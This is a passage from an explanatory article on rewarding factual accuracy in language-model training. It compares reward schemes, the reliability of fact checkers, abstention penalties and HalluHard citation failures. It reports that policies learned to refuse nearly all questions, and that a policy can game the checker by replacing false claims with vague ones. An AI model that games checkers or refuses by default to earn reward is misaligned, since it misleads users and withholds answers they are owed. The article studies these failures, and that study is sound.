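- FactGRPO's reward gave −1 to every other model's long answers because their reasoning was not in the required format, whatever the answers contained.
- KnowRL's factuality check looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions don't come with a title, so the check gave no useful signal on them.
- FAITH's reward model learned from labels that accept an answer if it appears inside the reference answer or the other way round, which can give full credit to an incomplete answer.

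When the researchers scored each model's answers with FLAME's own reward, the untrained model did better than FLAME.

The checker, VeriScore, was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, using the same kind of evidence as the checker. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The human raters in earlier experiments mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting false claims. However, the researchers judged only whether the evidence supported a claim, so if a web page was wrong, they and the checker would both have accepted its error.

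The choice of evidence also changed the results. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FactGRPO had scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence, but scored significantly above it with Wikipedia. A developer who used either source for the reward would teach the policy to prefer facts that the source contains.

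### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward can also discourage guessing by making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

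p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

The SimpleQA results look very different under this rule. The table converts the percentages into counts for the 1,000 questions and applies the penalty of 3.

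| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | −428 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | −319 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | −1,550 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | −2,804 |

FactGRPO and FAITH are the two most accurate models here. They got about 15 to 18 more questions right than the untrained model, but gave hundreds more wrong answers. With the penalty for wrong answers, all four models would have scored better by declining every question. The models were not told about the penalty, so the scores reflect their default behavior rather than their ability to follow the rule.

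KnowRL already used a version of this rule. Its correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. Subtracting 1 from each gives +1, −2 and 0, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 2/3. Declining therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of a right answer is below two thirds.

Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that training raised accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71%, similar to the rise from 1.92% to 4.56% that its developers had reported. But this measure counts only the questions the model answered, and its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The model gave 9 right answers and about 440 wrong ones before training, and 2 right and 33 wrong afterwards. Training made it state far fewer falsehoods without teaching it more facts. The reward should produce such a result on questions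 this hard for the model.

The same reward can also cause too many refusals. In four of the researchers' own training runs, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. Refusing everything is easy and earns more than guessing with less than two thirds accuracy, so the policy may learn to do it before it learns which questions it can answer. A run that first trained on examples and then used a lower learning rate kept refusals at about 0.2%.

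Rewarding abstention works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is 80% confident, it will answer under the rule with t = 0.75 and lose 0.2 points on average. The confident falsehoods that Guo and Li describe would also pass the threshold.

The checker's mistakes can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and the checker finds support for 80% of true claims and no false ones. The claim then has a 72% chance of being accepted. If an accepted claim scores 1 and a rejected claim scores −3, stating the claim has an expected score of −0.12, so the policy should leave it out. This would happen most often with facts that few sources mention.

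### Real sources that do not support the claim

Giving the model a search engine should help with facts it hasn't learned. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested how much search helps in conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They wrote 950 opening questions, and a language model playing the user added two follow-up questions to each. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where the researchers checked whether the packages and functions in the code existed.

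For each claim, the checker tests whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

Search cut the average failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases (35.6% against 33.5% without it), and Claude did slightly worse on programming (29.0% against 25.7%).

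The next table covers the questions about research papers. Its last column is the share of all failed claims minus the share of claims with a nonexistent or wrongly identified source.

| Model | All failed claims | Source missing or wrongly identified | Source real but claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
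| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. But GPT-5.2 was still about as likely to cite a real source that did not support its claim. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often, which may explain why it did better. A reward that only checked whether sources exist would miss most of the remaining failures.

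Finding such failures requires a checker that reads the source in full. SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns, while the HalluHard checker can download whole pages and PDFs. The HalluHard checker agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These figures come from only about 120 claims in ten answers, because the annotators had to understand the papers first, which took around ten hours. Such human checks are too slow to supply rewards for training.

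A true claim can fail in HalluHard if its citation is wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the 30% rate for Claude as incorrect information, which the test can't establish. The questions are deliberately difficult, and both models date from late 2025. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.2 had lower failure rates than GPT-5 in all four subjects.

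Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions without requiring citations. Models often abstained when asked about an invented painting or paper, but tended to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that models have seen just enough about obscure items to attempt an answer. If so, training a model to abstain on invented items would not teach it to abstain on obscure ones, where guessing does more harm because wrong answers are harder to recognise.

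### Claims that no source can settle

Some claims have an answer that nobody recorded, such as what two people said in private. Others concern the future or events too recent for any source to cover. A claim that no study has found a certain effect is also hard to check, because a search can disprove it with one example but cannot confirm it by finding nothing. Checking a model's claim that it double-checked its answer would require a record of what the model did, not a reference work.

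Sources can also disagree. Historians may dispute why a war began, and a checker that stops at the first supporting page would accept either explanation. Some claims, such as that a policy was fair or a novel is overrated, depend partly on values, so a reference can show who holds an opinion but not that the opinion is correct.

Checking claims one at a time also misses what an answer implies. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a shopping assistant wrote about deeper blacks, hinting that the televisions had OLED displays. A checker could find support for the statement about blacks and miss the hint. It could also pass a medical answer in which every statement is true but a serious side effect is missing.

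A policy can exploit these gaps. VeriScore ignores statements that evidence could not confirm, so replacing a false claim with a vague one raises precision. If the answer about Marie Curie ended with "her death was a great loss to science" instead of "died in 1936", its precision would rise from 0.8 to 1, although the reader would still not know when she died.
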